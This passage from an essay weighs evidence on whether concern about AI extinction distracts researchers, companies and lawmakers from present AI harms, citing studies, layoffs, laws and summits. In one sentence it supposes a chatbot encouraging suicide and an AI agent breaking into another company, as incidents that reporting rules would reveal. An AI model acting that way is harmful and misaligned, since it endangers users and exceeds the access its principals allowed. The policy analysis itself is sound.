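*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) counted papers at leading AI conferences by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The share of papers about AI safety, broadly defined, rose from about 9% in 2022 to about 12% in 2025. The main topics throughout were factual errors and misinformation, and discrimination and hate speech. The study did not count papers on loss of control, so it could not have detected a shift towards that topic. However, Silva found 28 papers in six years on the topics closest to a catastrophe, too few to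 have crowded out much else at those conferences.

Chalkidis and Søgaard found that researchers neglected a different sort of present harm. Out of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with the effects of relying on AI on people's thinking and mental health, and none dealt with the loss of skills. They suggest several reasons: companies concentrate on harms that the law already covers or that put customers off, some harms are easier to identify than others, easy problems lead to quick publications, and academics tend to follow the industry. They don't list talk of extinction as a reason, though they admit that their list rests heavily on their own perceptions.

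Work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms are more likely to compete directly for a company's responsible AI budget. Lazar and Nelson noted cuts to ethics teams in 2023. A shift toward catastrophic risks may have caused those cuts, but technology companies were also laying off staff in many other departments at the time.

Cuts to work on present harms are weak evidence that concern about extinction caused them, as Meta's case shows. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, dismissed fears of extinction. That same month Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". So a company can cut its work on present harms while complaining that extinction is a distraction from them. To show that concern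 about extinction causes such cuts, researchers would have to find that companies with that concern make more of them than companies without it.

### What lawmakers and officials do

O'Sullivan's most specific argument is about law. He grants that President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination, but objects that its heaviest duties fell on developers of the largest models. Even the European Union's AI Act, which regulates present harms, has a section on the risks of the most capable general models. He concludes that political energy centres on "future, speculative systems".

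Others cited the same executive order as evidence against distraction, because it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". They were judging how many harms the order covered, while O'Sullivan was judging how strictly it dealt with each. He is right about the difference in strictness, but the limits of presidential power may explain it. The Defense Production Act, an old law, let the president demand information from companies, while new rights for people harmed by algorithms would mostly have needed Congress. When President Trump revoked the order, he ended both its protections for workers and tenants and its requirements for large developers.

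In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues cite California as evidence that lawmakers have not abandoned present harms. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which was meant to prevent AI from causing mass casualties. One of his objections was that the bill ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

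Lawmakers continued to act on both present harms and catastrophic risks. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. That autumn Newsom signed one law requiring large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and another requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to prepare for users who talk about suicide.

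In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar made the most ambitious American proposal against extinction from AI, a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced research until the country had a strict safety regime. It has not become law. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) defended their alarm against others on the left who called it "criti-hype", or criticism that helps technology companies by exaggerating what they can do.

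Displacement is easier to see at international meetings. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the speculative risks that governments discuss, citing the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process as examples. At Bletchley, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to catastrophe. The fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness.

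Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from harms to individuals up to harms to the biosphere. Their review is good evidence of what researchers had written about, but they did not count what governments discussed, so they did not measure the gap between the two.

The organisers of the Bletchley summit said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, because a climate summit also concentrates on global warming instead of the loss of local habitats. But this division of work helps people with present problems only if the other bodies act. The summit also had a lasting effect, because the institute that Britain announced there still studies catastrophic risks. The government did not rule out a focus on bias at the institute until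 2025, amid hostility to "woke AI", so it is not clear that concern about extinction had much to do with that decision.

### Whether talk of extinction is the cause

Swoboda and colleagues examine the logic of the distraction argument more carefully than most people on either side. They list four alleged effects of talk about existential risk:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
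- It lets companies direct public discussion towards the future.
- It makes politicians write laws about future systems.

For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this rise more simply than warnings about extinction do. It impressed investors and frightened people at the same time, so investment and fear would have risen together even if neither affected the other. The researchers also say that more investment could pay for work on both present and catastrophic harms.

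They admit that AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that tobacco and energy executives were too, and usually played down the dangers of their products. On this view, AI executives are influential because they are rich and powerful, and would be influential even if nobody mentioned extinction.

Their case is weakest on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. One of their main examples is that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from Gemini "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. Any company will respond to a scandal about its own product, so this doesn't show what Google prefers to discuss the rest of the time. The executives' warnings of September 2026 are better evidence that companies do steer discussion towards the future, though not that this distracts anyone.

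To assess public interest, Swoboda and colleagues rely on evidence from 2023, when searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew. Bender, Whittaker and some other critics of the focus on extinction also gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the warnings. These results are early and fairly weak, partly because ChatGPT made people curious about everything to do with AI, which could have hidden any loss of interest in present harms that the warnings caused.

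Swoboda and colleagues show that people who assert the distraction hypothesis have rarely supported it, but not that it is false. They concede that talk of extinction could cause some distraction. Their examples end in 2024, and one co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk. Their three questions are still the right ones to ask, including about evidence that favours their own side.

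### A fixed budget or a growing one

In much of this dispute, one side is talking about the share of attention that present harms receive and the other about the amount. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues complain about emphasis, which is a matter of share, while Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention to present harms has not fallen. Both kinds of claim can be true at once. If a newspaper published 90 stories about AI's present harms and ten about extinction from AI in 2022, then 140 and 60 the next year, the share about present harms would have fallen from 90% to 70% even though the number had risen.

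Neither figure shows whether the 60 stories about extinction took attention from present harms. They did only if the editor would otherwise have printed more stories about a subject like biased software, rather than one like football. Noema's essay on the "illusion" of existential risk argues that attention is finite and that people take cues from one another about what to attend to. But the essay's main concern is that AI would draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, not from other harms of AI.

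The same measure can also address both concerns. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would reveal both a chatbot that encourages suicide and an agent that breaks into another company. Other measures compete for time, and a team with six months would have to choose between them. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which is useful against present harms but may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

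Some people who fear extinction, such as Yudkowsky, make the opposite complaint, that work on present harms distracts from their cause. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not test this complaint, which needs the same kind of evidence as the original one.

Environmental campaigners face a similar question about air pollution and climate change. Air pollution contributes to about one death in ten worldwide, while many of the worst effects of climate change are still to come. Burning fuel causes both problems, so closing a coal power station helps with both. Many rich countries had reduced their air pollution before they began to worry about the climate, so that worry did not displace their efforts to clean the air. But nobody knows whether people in Delhi would have cleaner air today if international campaigners had talked less about the climate.

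The evidence against the distraction hypothesis is strongest for public opinion, the only version tested with experiments. For law, the evidence contradicts the strong claim that politicians stop acting on present harms, but nobody has tested the weaker claim that they do less than they otherwise would. Researchers could begin with resources that are limited, such as a parliamentary committee's hearings each year or a data protection regulator's investigators. If fewer of these were devoted to present harms after 2023 in countries where ministers took up the risk of human extinction, but not in similar countries where ministers ignored it, critics would have much better evidence than they have now.
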